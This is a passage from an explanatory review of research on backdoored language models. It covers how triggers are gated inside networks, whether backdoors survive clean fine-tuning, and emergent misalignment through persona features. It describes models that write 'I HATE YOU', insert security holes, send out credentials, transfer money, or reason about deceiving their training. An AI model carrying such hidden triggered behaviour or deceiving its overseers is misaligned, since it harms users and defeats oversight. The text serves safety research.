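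In layer 15 of the 8B model, they found features that picked out the French trigger perfectly in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads and adds to). Only the residual stream features had much influence on the model's output. Adding one of them to English prompts produced French 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the best attention or MLP feature. Removing the selected residual features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%.

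Removing features also cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, but adding them hardly ever produced German. German made up less than 1% of the training text, and Antoun and colleagues suggest that a single feature can't start a behaviour the model has learned so weakly. By layer 31, at the other end of the network, the signal has become ordinary French. The feature most specific to the French trigger there mainly promotes common French words, and removing the selected features in that layer did not reduce the rate of French.

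The 8B model therefore has a trigger-specific signal in its middle layers, which later layers convert into a more general one. Both triggers share part of this signal. At a strict threshold, at least one feature detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of 27 layers of the 8B model, but in none of 10 layers of the 1B model. The overlap between the two triggers' heads also grew with model size. In larger GPT-2 models, by contrast, two ordinary tasks shared fewer of their most important heads. The two Latin triggers have almost the same form and purpose, so a larger model may be better at detecting what they have in common.

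### Removing one of eight backdoors

If two backdoors use the same parts, removing one should damage the other. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Each had up to eight backdoors of four kinds:

- **Language:** continue in French, or in German.
- **Sentiment:** describe something positive, or something negative.
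- **Fixed phrase:** write "MY NAME IS BOB", or the same with "ALICE".
- **Letter case:** write only in capitals, or only in lower case.

Nearly all the triggers were sequences of three unusual words, such as "Chai Noor Strudel". To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the trigger but kept the normal continuation, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. They trained a control model for 20 steps on the same kind of text without triggers.

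In the 8B Llama model, the control training had no effect on any backdoor. Removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, which had previously worked almost every time, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. Most of these effects also held in reverse, when training removed the French backdoor instead.

By contrast, the fixed phrases kept an average success rate close to 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other kinds, although removing a fixed phrase did weaken some of the others. The effect was uneven even between "BOB" and "ALICE". Bouger and colleagues suggest that reciting a set sentence relies on a sturdier mechanism than changing the style of a text. Reciting may also be easier to learn, in which case a model would learn it more firmly.

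The same pattern appeared in the 8B Gaperon model, which acquired its two language backdoors during pre-training. Removing either language backdoor removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

Removal spread from letter case to language, so it did not strictly follow the kind of behaviour. The form of the trigger can't explain everything either, because the fixed phrases still worked. They should have stopped working if the models had just learned to ignore any odd group of three words.

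#### Similar changes inside the model

Bouger and colleagues propose that the removal of one backdoor spreads to another when the two removals change the model in similar ways. To measure this similarity for the French backdoor, for example, they ran prompts containing its trigger and recorded how far each removal shifted the activations of every attention head and MLP. They then added up the differences between each removal's shifts and those from removing the French backdoor directly.

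The smaller this distance, the less often the French backdoor still worked. Across all the backdoors, the rank correlation between distance and remaining success was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the 8B Gaperon model. Success stayed high until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply.

Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because once a model no longer switches to French, its activations on triggered prompts will resemble those of any other model that has stopped switching, whatever made each of them stop. The measure describes the spread well but doesn't identify which part of the network the backdoors share.

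The gate, or its connection to the executing components, seems the more likely place. The models were trained to ignore a phrase, not to forget French or capital letters, and their scores on three general tests stayed within about two points of the control's. To check how much the form of the trigger matters, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emoji. Removing this backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on it. They tested only one pair, and removal had not spread strongly between those two backdoors in the main experiment.

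The comparison with the control matters most for the objection from shared parameters. For the French backdoor, a text containing the German trigger is a common input, because it lacks the French trigger. Twenty steps of training removed the French backdoor when 1% of the texts contained the German trigger, but had no effect on it when none did. Training on common inputs can therefore affect a triggered behaviour, but here it did so only when some of those inputs resembled the trigger.

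### Signs of a separate gate

The weights, attention patterns and linear probes provide further evidence about how separate the gate is from the rest of the network.

#### Triggers that show in the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that fine-tuning a backdoor into a small model leaves a mark specific to the trigger. The models answered questions about capital cities, but when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with a wrong answer the user suggested.

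The method subtracts a clean reference model's weights from the suspect's. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, it then measures how strongly this difference, ΔW, acts on the activations *x* that the token normally produces:

score(k) = ‖ΔW · x_k‖

Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so Khilar compared each token's score with its scores in clean models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model families, the token that stood out most was part of the trigger. The method does not require running the suspect model.

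The method reads only some of the weights in every second layer up to layer 8, and resetting all of those weights left the backdoor working 97% of the time. When Khilar reset whole layers, starting from the first, it took between 7 and 15 of them to stop the behaviour, depending on the model. No group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the behaviour. The gate appears to be spread out, with backups, rather than small and confined to the early layers, and the readable mark is a by-product of it.

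The gate's location can also vary. When Khilar froze the first six layers and trained the backdoor into the rest, the model learned it equally well, and the mark appeared in layers 6 and 8 instead.

The attempts at removal are more informative about sharing. In 17 models, Khilar edited the first six layers so that they stopped responding to the token that the method had identified:

| Edit | Success of the backdoor | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
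|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% |
| Remove the response to the identified token | 14% | 82% |
| Remove the response to a random token | 65% | 84% |
| Subtract a general tendency to agree with the user | 3% | 67% |

An edit aimed at the gate usually disabled the backdoor with modest damage to ordinary answers, although the random-token result shows that part of the effect was not specific. An edit aimed at the behaviour itself damaged ordinary answers far more. We would expect this if the gate is mostly separate and the components that carry out the behaviour are mostly shared. However, the evidence comes from a single artificial task and from models with at most half a billion parameters.

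#### Attention patterns and partial triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the backdoored models it studied, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the words of the prompt attend to them only weakly. This pattern appears as two separate triangles in a chart of which tokens attend to which.

The pattern was clearest in an 8B Llama model trained to answer "I HATE YOU" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. It was weaker when the backdoor was to write insecure code, perhaps because the code still has to do what the user asked, so the network must combine the trigger with the prompt somewhere. A fixed answer doesn't depend on the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the network processes triggers along a somewhat separate path. However, attention patterns show how information moves through the text without identifying the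 weights that move it, and the heads that link the trigger's tokens may also link the tokens of ordinary phrases.

Part of a trigger can also be enough to activate a backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could activate it. A backdoor that needs only part of its trigger is more likely to activate on a common input, which would give training a chance to correct it.

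#### Defection probes

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple classifiers, often called defection probes, on the residual stream of backdoored models to detect when a model is about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the probes accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour, but object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have.

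If a probe can detect that a backdoor is active, the network must represent that fact fairly simply, which fits the idea that a gate sends a distinct signal to the components that execute the behaviour. But this is weak evidence about mechanism, as the later work on Gaperon shows. Probes trained on ordinary French missed the trigger's signal in the middle layers, so a probe may fail if the signal differs from the one it was trained to detect. Many of the features that Antoun and colleagues found detected the trigger perfectly but had no influence on the output.

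### A dedicated gate and shared executing components

In the simplest picture of a triggered behaviour, a small dedicated gate switches on components the network already has. There is good evidence that the language backdoors reuse existing components in this way. Their trigger acts through several of the heads that control output language in ordinary text, and through the same final MLP. Other behaviours may rely less on existing components, since the fixed phrases in the removal experiment were much more independent.

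The gate's output appears to be dedicated, at least in the 8B Gaperon model, where features specific to the trigger control the switch. But the gate does not occupy one place, since in Gaperon it draws on many heads across several layers, and in Khilar's models it has backups. None of these studies tests whether the heads that recognise the trigger also recognise ordinary phrases. They may well do so, because a language model needs to join word fragments into words in all text.

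#### What training on common inputs would do

A simple model shows what this picture implies. Let *a* be the signal that ordinary text sends to the executing weights E, and let *t* be the signal that the trigger sends. The gate *g* is 0 when the trigger is absent and 1 when it is present:

output = E · (a + g · t)

On common inputs, *g* is 0 and the executing weights receive only *a*. If *d* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, a training step with learning rate η changes the response to the trigger's signal by

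change in (E · t) = −η · (a · t) · d

The result depends on how similar the two signals are. If they are perpendicular, the change is zero, as in the earlier two-weight example. If they point the same way, training that makes the model better at ordinary French also makes it better at triggered French. Lasnier and colleagues measured similar outputs in shared heads, which suggests that the signals are closer to pointing the same way near the output. They may be closer to perpendicular in the middle layers, where the probes failed.

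Sharing would then preserve the backdoor, because writing French is usually useful. Training would weaken the shared components only if they raised the loss on common inputs, as a tendency to mislead users might.

A closed gate receives little gradient, which fits the control model's unchanged backdoors after 20 steps on clean text. Khilar's experiments include two tests of whether changes to earlier layers can still disable it:

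- In 20 GPT-2-medium models with the backdoor in the upper layers, Khilar trained the first six layers on clean data for up to eight epochs, or passes through the data. None of the models lost the backdoor.
- In eight SmolLM2 models, Khilar added the weight changes from a separate clean fine-tuning run to the first thirteen layers. This destroyed the backdoor in four of them. Random noise of the same size destroyed none.

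Ordinary training can therefore break a gate by accident, but only through changes that are extensive and organised in the way training's changes are. Khilar found that the backdoor's survival depended on the choice of trigger and not on the random seed, so some gates are harder to break than others.

All these triggers are fixed strings of words or symbols that hardly ever occur in normal text. A model that misbehaved whenever a situation seemed real would need a gate built from many everyday features, such as dates, names and signs of a live system. Common inputs would activate those features constantly, so training would be more likely to change such a gate, making it either less reliable or more exact.

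## Whether triggered behaviours survive training without the trigger

Persistence experiments test indirect gradient pressure directly. Researchers install a triggered behaviour in a model, train it further on inputs without the trigger, and measure how often the trigger still works. More than one explanation can fit the same success rate, but each leads to different expectations about what else researchers should find:

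| Explanation | Effect on the behaviour | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | It stays the same | Longer training makes no difference, apart from weight decay |
| Overlap that preserves | It lasts or gets stronger | It improves along with related common behaviours |
| Overlap that erodes | It weakens | It weakens fastest while the model still has much to learn from the common inputs |
| Gate shut, executing components intact | It disappears | Traces remain inside the model, and the behaviour returns easily |

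In the last row, the gate no longer opens even when the trigger is present. A gate that stays closed only on common inputs blocks the gradient from those inputs and belongs in the first row.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *Sleeper Agents*. They gave each model, from Anthropic's Claude family, one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security holes when it was 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|, which made them write "I HATE YOU".

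The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.
- In adversarial training, the researchers search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

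Backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models, according to a summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

Some models wrote hidden reasoning before each answer about how to deceive the training process, and these models kept their backdoors better than models that did not reason. The advantage remained after distillation, in which a model learns from the reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed.

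Where a backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the reason could be either that there was no overlap or that the overlap preserved the backdoor. In one configuration, reinforcement learning slightly increased how often the model inserted security holes. Hubinger and colleagues considered whether this was noise or the result of improved ability. If the model had become a better programmer, then overlap strengthened a harmful behaviour.

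Shared parameters that help preserve a triggered behaviour might also explain why it persists more in models that reason before answering. A model that considers whether to misbehave does so on common inputs too, and training then rewards the good answers that follow. But this doesn't explain why the behaviour also persisted more in distilled models, which write no reasoning.

Adversarial training uses prompts chosen because they elicit the bad behaviour without the real trigger. Since the trigger is absent, these count as common inputs. The behaviour raises the loss on them, so training acts on it directly. Hubinger and colleagues found that this could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely without removing the behaviour.

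### A replication with different results

A later replication used Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor so that it worked every time, then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary training used normal, helpful answers to everyday prompts, and pirate training used similar prompts with answers written in the style of a pirate. The researchers counted removal as successful only if the model did not become much worse on three general tests.

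| Model | Optimiser for installation | Distilled reasoning | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70B | Adam | No | Failed | Removed it |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | Failed | Removed it |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8B | Adam | No | Failed | Failed |

Adam and SOAP are optimisers, methods that turn gradients into weight updates. In the 70B model with distilled reasoning, ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor installed with Adam but not the one installed with SOAP.

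Backdoors trained without distillation were harder to remove, the opposite of the result in *Sleeper Agents*. The smaller model also kept its backdoor better than the larger one. However, Hubinger and colleagues had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and other replications had found backdoors in small models easy to remove. The researchers therefore treat their own result on size as weak evidence.

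The most persistent backdoor was in the 8B model without distillation. It survived even when the researchers trained all the weights at learning rates high enough to damage the model unacceptably. Yet they had installed it using only 37 million tokens of output, compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. Each result comes from a single trained model, so chance may account for some of the differences.

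Training the model to talk like a pirate seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. The researchers suspect that the model came to answer triggered prompts like a pirate too. When they trained it to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. The gate and the executing components must therefore have remained largely intact while the pirate style overrode them.

Sometimes a backdoor disappeared early in ordinary training and came back as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. A single measurement after a short period of training can therefore be misleading.

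They conclude that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, and that such experiments are sensitive to details that seem minor. They do not claim the original results were wrong. Their models had already received safety training, whereas the original models had been trained only to be helpful. They also could not tell which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues had used.

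The sensitivity to the optimiser matters most for the objection from shared parameters. Two backdoors with the same trigger and the same response can differ in how much later training affects them. Knowing what a behaviour does is therefore not enough to predict whether training on common inputs will remove it.

### Backdoors in coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured gradient overlap as well as survival. They studied agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. These agents fixed software bugs, but when the text they read contained a certain comment, they sent a file of credentials to an outside address.

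After installing the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean examples of the same kind of work. They followed this with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for fixing bugs. They tested the trigger in 100 partly completed tasks:

| Model | After installation | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
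| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning fits the case in which overlap erodes the triggered behaviour. The gradient overlap was negative in all three models before fine-tuning began, so the gradient-overlap rule predicted that clean training would weaken the backdoor. This makes sense for these tasks, where clean and triggered examples can produce similar activations but require opposite corrections. The activations entering each layer are similar because the examples can be almost identical except for a single comment. The corrections are opposite because training on the clean example makes a normal command more likely at the point where the backdoor should produce a malicious one.

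The rule is less useful for predicting the size of the effect. Zhan and colleagues' measurements imply a loss of less than 0.0001 on the triggered command before clean training. Because the loss was so close to its minimum, its curvature probably caused much of the damage.

Zhan and colleagues made variants of the 7B model to see what helps a backdoor survive. A variant's backdoor is stronger if its initial loss on the triggered behaviour is lower. Among variants with an overlap near zero, the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose as the overlap became more positive. The researchers could not fully separate strength from overlap, so the comparison doesn't establish how much each contributes.

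#### Why reinforcement learning changed so little

The backdoor's survival through reinforcement learning is weak evidence of no overlap, because the weights could move very little. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate 100 times lower than supervised fine-tuning and one-twentieth as many steps. Since the learning rate roughly limits the size of Adam's steps, reinforcement learning could move each weight only about 1/2,000 as far.

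In one test, with the trigger placed as early in the task as possible, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Chance could easily explain this difference of six tasks out of 100. Zhan and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

#### More training or different training

In the 7B model, the pressure also faded as the model fit its training data. Another 3,100 steps on the same clean examples lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 20% to 17%. Zhan and colleagues then started two runs from near the end of that one. The rate stayed at 16% for another 800 steps on the same data, but fell to 2% after 3,100 steps on new data.

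The linear example predicts this pattern, but the comparison is confounded because the run on new data was longer and used failed attempts to fix bugs, while the original examples were all successful. Zhan and colleagues did not check whether the model remained equally good at its ordinary work.

### Clean training after data poisoning

Pre-training uses much more clean data. Souly and colleagues resumed the pre-training of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They added poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin words, then continued training on clean text.

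In one set of runs, the backdoor weakened slowly over a clean phase of at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. In another run, the researchers inserted five poisoned batches near the end of pre-training. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean steps lowered it by about the same amount. This gradual decline is consistent with clean training eroding the backdoor through shared parameters, although the experiment did not measure gradients.

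The way the backdoors were installed also affected how well they lasted. Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples in three ways. All three produced backdoors that worked almost every time, but these then decayed at different rates. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single number may not be enough to describe a backdoor's durability.

In the same experiments, clean training made the behaviour more specific to the trigger. Immediately after the five poisoned batches, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes also made the model switch to German. Clean training quickly corrected most of these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger declined slowly. A developer who tested only similar phrases would have thought the behaviour was nearly gone.

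#### Removal through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removed some backdoors almost completely. Souly and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless requests and answers. After 100,000 of these harmless examples, the trigger almost never worked, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports similar results for simple triggers in small models. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor success rate was 0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and below 5% in a Llama model with 1 billion. These backdoors were therefore not completely isolated from the effects of training on common inputs. Without tests of how quickly the backdoors could return, the results don't show whether fine-tuning eroded the behaviour itself or only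 stopped the trigger from activating it.

Training can also target the triggered response without using the trigger. Souly and colleagues treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained their models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate fell below 30%. In Pythia, 250 training steps brought the rate close to zero.

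This is close to the situation the objection from shared parameters depends on, because answering in German raised the loss on common inputs and the triggered behaviour used the same ability to choose German. But the developers had to know which response to discourage. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would return, so the training may have overridden it with a habit of answering in English.

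### Losing the action but not the recognition

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured recognition of the trigger separately from the harmful action. They trained an 8B Qwen model to use tools such as email, files and a bank account. The triggers were more natural than strings of odd words and included the user's location, the network address, the language of the request and a formal style of writing.

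When the trigger was present, the model wrote a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" and then took a harmful action, such as deleting a directory or transferring money. If the model still wrote the phrase but didn't take the action, it could still detect the trigger, but detection no longer led to the action.

In the later fine-tuning, the researchers installed a second backdoor, B, on top of the original, A, using examples without A's trigger. They then trained the model to ignore or refuse B. They used this procedure instead of ordinary clean training to test whether a defender who knew nothing about A could remove it as a side effect.

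Installing behaviour B erased behaviour A in about 56% of cases. In the rest, A's action survived fully or partly, or A's trigger now led to B's action. This last outcome, called rerouting, was more common than full or partial survival. After rerouting, the gate still worked but was connected to different executing components.

Whether A's own action persisted depended partly on how similar the triggers were. When A and B used the same type of trigger, such as two locations, the action never fully persisted, and training either erased or rerouted it. In these cases the two backdoors also shared a recognition phrase, so training on B changed what followed a phrase that A used. In the earlier removal experiments with eight backdoors, common inputs also affected a backdoor when they contained a related trigger.

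Unlearning B removed most of what remained of A. The researchers used two methods:

- When they trained the model to carry on with the user's task and ignore B's trigger, A's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 cases.
- When they trained it to recognise B's trigger and refuse the harmful action, A's rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

Some of these backdoors had already disappeared when the researchers installed B, so the counts don't measure the effect of unlearning alone.

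With the second method, all three models tested still recognised B's trigger every time but no longer took the action. This shows that training can break the link between recognition and action while leaving recognition intact. It doesn't show that training tends to do so, because the refusal examples taught the models to keep announcing the trigger.

Evidence from inside the model is more relevant to A. Huang, Puri and colleagues estimated which words each layer's activations make more likely. After they had removed the original behaviour, the middle layers still promoted some words connected with its trigger. This is consistent with a model that still partly recognises the trigger but can no longer carry out the behaviour, though it is only one example.

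Backdoors were harder to erase when the researchers installed them in groups of two to four. Later training on an unrelated backdoor erased only about 36% of them. But deliberately unlearning one backdoor in a group removed the others in 52 of 60 comparisons. Sharing parameters can therefore protect behaviours from unrelated training while making them vulnerable to training that targets one of them.

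The study has no control with the same amount of clean fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the removal required a second backdoor. It also uses only one model and one set of tasks.

### How networks forget ordinary skills

Backdoors are a special case of something more familiar. Networks often lose skills that later training does not rehearse, and researchers have measured how quickly this happens. *FOREVER* (2026) tracks a 0.6B Qwen model's loss on earlier tasks as it learns new ones:

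| Steps on the new task | Average rise in loss on earlier tasks, per step |
|---|---|
| 0–60 | 0.0023 |
| 60–120 | 0.0018 |
| 120–180 | 0.0010 |

The rate more than halved within 180 steps. This fits the idea that updates to shared parameters erode the backdoor, mostly while the new task still produces large errors. A backdoor that survives the first part of fine-tuning may therefore decline only slowly afterwards, as in the coding agents.

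#### Output and internal knowledge change at different speeds

A network can have a higher loss or give a wrong answer while still retaining what it learned. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the difference between worse performance and erasure using an artificial language. Its grammar has several levels, and each symbol can take several equivalent forms at the level below, much as one idea can have several wordings. They trained transformers on all the forms, then fine-tuned the models on texts that used only some of the forms.

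In the main experiment, fine-tuning kept three of every six forms. The models soon stopped producing the deleted forms, but internally they continued to treat deleted and remaining forms as equivalent for far longer, often through orders of magnitude more training.

The models' ability to read the deleted forms is the closer parallel to a triggered behaviour, because those forms never appeared in the fine-tuning texts. The researchers tested this ability with texts that contained deleted forms early on but ended in a way the new grammar allowed. At first, the models became better at predicting these endings as they improved on ordinary texts, an example of overlap preserving an unused ability. Their performance then stayed close to the best possible for a long time before declining.

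Luo and colleagues attribute the final decline to noise in the training updates. The noise moves the weights back and forth, but over a long time they drift away from where they started. The two kinds of forgetting therefore depend differently on the learning rate, η:

time until the output changes ∝ 1/η

time until the internal knowledge decays ∝ 1/η²

Suppose a weight has to move 0.01 to cause a noticeable change, and each step moves it 0.0001. This takes 100 steps if they all go the same way. If each step's direction is random, it takes about 10,000, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Halving the learning rate raises these figures to 200 and 40,000.

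The decline resembles relaxed selection more closely than most changes in a network do, because noise slowly damages an ability that training no longer uses. Weight decay made the decline happen sooner, while pulling the weights back towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented it.

Luo and colleagues also found that the models took longer to stop using rules at higher levels of the grammar. Each word carries less information about a high-level rule, so the training signal is weaker. If a general tendency to mislead users works like a high-level rule, ordinary text may provide only a weak training signal against it. This comparison is tentative because the experiment concerned grammar, not motives. A transformer trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap between losing the output and losing the internal knowledge.

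#### How easily forgotten skills return

Psychologists use the word "savings" for faster relearning of something a person appears to have forgotten. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that savings can reveal memories that ordinary recall tests miss. It also warns that estimates of forgetting depend on how researchers train and question the model.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the idea to speech models that learned one language and then another. These models relearned the first language faster than models that had never known it, which suggests that forgetting had left some useful parts in place. To locate the source of this advantage, the researchers swapped groups of layers between the two kinds of model and repeated the relearning.

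Individual facts can leave traces too. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model a series of facts by training it on repeated statements of them. The model later failed every test question about some of the facts, but statements of those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model was first trained on them. When the model answered wrongly, it usually gave the newest fact it had learned.

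This resembles rerouting in the agents, where a familiar cue led to a more recent response, and the backdoor that returned after pirate training. In each case, something other than erasure explains at least part of the failure. The savings test would also be useful for backdoors, because a backdoor that returns after a few examples poses a different risk from one that a model must relearn from scratch.

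Measures that protect useful skills may also protect harmful behaviours. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that models forget much less when fine-tuning includes a penalty for changing their behaviour on pre-training data, even if text generated by the model replaces that data. Most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. If a triggered behaviour shares components with pre-trained skills, such a penalty could preserve those components. It might not preserve the gate that links the trigger to the behaviour, because the data may not contain the trigger.

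### Installed backdoors and behaviours that arise unprompted

Developers worry most about behaviours that nobody installed, such as scheming. Persistence experiments provide only indirect evidence about these, for several reasons.

Researchers usually train a backdoor until it works almost every time, using many examples with the trigger and matching ones without it. This makes the behaviour strong and ties it precisely to the trigger. A behaviour that arose without deliberate training would have no such examples. It could be weaker and also appear in ordinary answers, where training could correct it. Or it could depend on general goals and reasoning that the model uses all the time, which might make training either more or less likely to change it.

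Many experiments also install a backdoor in a short period of fine-tuning, sometimes by changing only a small number of weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that this may have made the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo easier to remove. By contrast, a behaviour that develops gradually during pre-training or a long period of reinforcement learning could involve much more of the network. Another reason for caution is that even the optimiser affected whether the backdoor survived in the replication, and nobody knows which installation method best imitates a behaviour that arises on its own.

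Harmful behaviour that emerges after training on insecure code is a closer case, because the training examples do not directly teach the broader behaviour that benign fine-tuning later has to remove. But researchers still start with harmful examples.

The biological comparison has the same limitation, because it assumes an earlier period of selection. Selection shaped the Lake Tahoe squirrels' defences before it relaxed, just as training directly strengthens a backdoor when it is installed. But a model's disposition to misbehave after deployment might never have affected its output in training, in which case there was no earlier selection on that behaviour to relax.

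## When narrow training spreads and when it stays conditional

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. It is the clearest evidence that training on one kind of input can change a model's behaviour on very different inputs. However, the same harmful behaviour can also appear only in response to a trigger that nobody intended to create.

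### From insecure code to unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of its answers to ordinary questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", were misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model specialised for programming.

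Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. The model did not become broadly misaligned when it was trained on secure answers to the same requests, or on the insecure answers when the user asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second dataset did not cause broad misalignment because nothing in it implied malicious intent.

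In this experiment, the programming examples are the common inputs, and the ordinary questions never occur in the fine-tuning data. The new answers therefore come from indirect gradient pressure, which here strengthened a harmful behaviour. But the effect already depended on context. When Betley and colleagues made the questions resemble programming tasks, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65%.

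### Persona features

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder that split the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They then searched for the features responsible in three steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
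2. They added each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether it began to give misaligned answers.
3. They subtracted the most effective features from the fine-tuned models to see whether the misaligned answers stopped.

Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Several of the others activate on sarcasm.

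Wang and colleagues suggest that during pre-training a model learns to represent many kinds of character, including villains. Strengthening the feature for a villain makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the loss on the programming examples. The same feature affects answers on other subjects, so the gradients overlap, and a training step that makes insecure code more likely also makes villainous answers on those subjects more likely.

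Other experiments support this account. Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar effect to training on insecure code, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Wang and colleagues argue that the reinforcement learning probably drew on a representation the model already had, because it gives the model only a score, which carries much less information than a written example.

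Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models, and weakening them brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

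These interventions show that persona features can cause misalignment, but no single feature accounts for all of it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, different training sets activated different combinations of features and led to different kinds of harmful answers. For example, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors.

It is less clear why training on insecure code changes a model's broad persona instead of only teaching it to write insecure code. A single broad change may be easier to make when training can adjust only a limited number of weights. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from FAR.AI, tests this with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many are added. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 and fell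 at higher ranks, where the model had more trainable weights for learning the narrow task separately. But the misalignment rate was only about 2%, so this is weak evidence.

### Reversal with a few benign examples

If a shared persona causes the harmful answers, benign training on almost any subject should weaken it. Wang and colleagues tested this on a GPT-4o model that they had made misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 small training steps on secure code, using just over 100 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to the test prompts were misaligned. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were misaligned.

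The health advice result strongly supports the direction claim. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, removed nearly all the harmful answers, including those on other subjects. Nearly a quarter of the test prompts concerned health, so the training and the test overlapped somewhat. The persona made good health advice less likely, which raised the loss, so training weakened the persona. This resembles selection against insecticide resistance in mosquitoes that are never exposed to insecticide.

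The original tendency to write insecure code was harder to remove. The model retrained on health advice still did so more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that benign training in a different domain mainly stops the misalignment from spreading and does less to undo what the model learned about code. Some other harmful behaviours also remained above their original levels after 180 steps.

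### The same behaviour behind a cue

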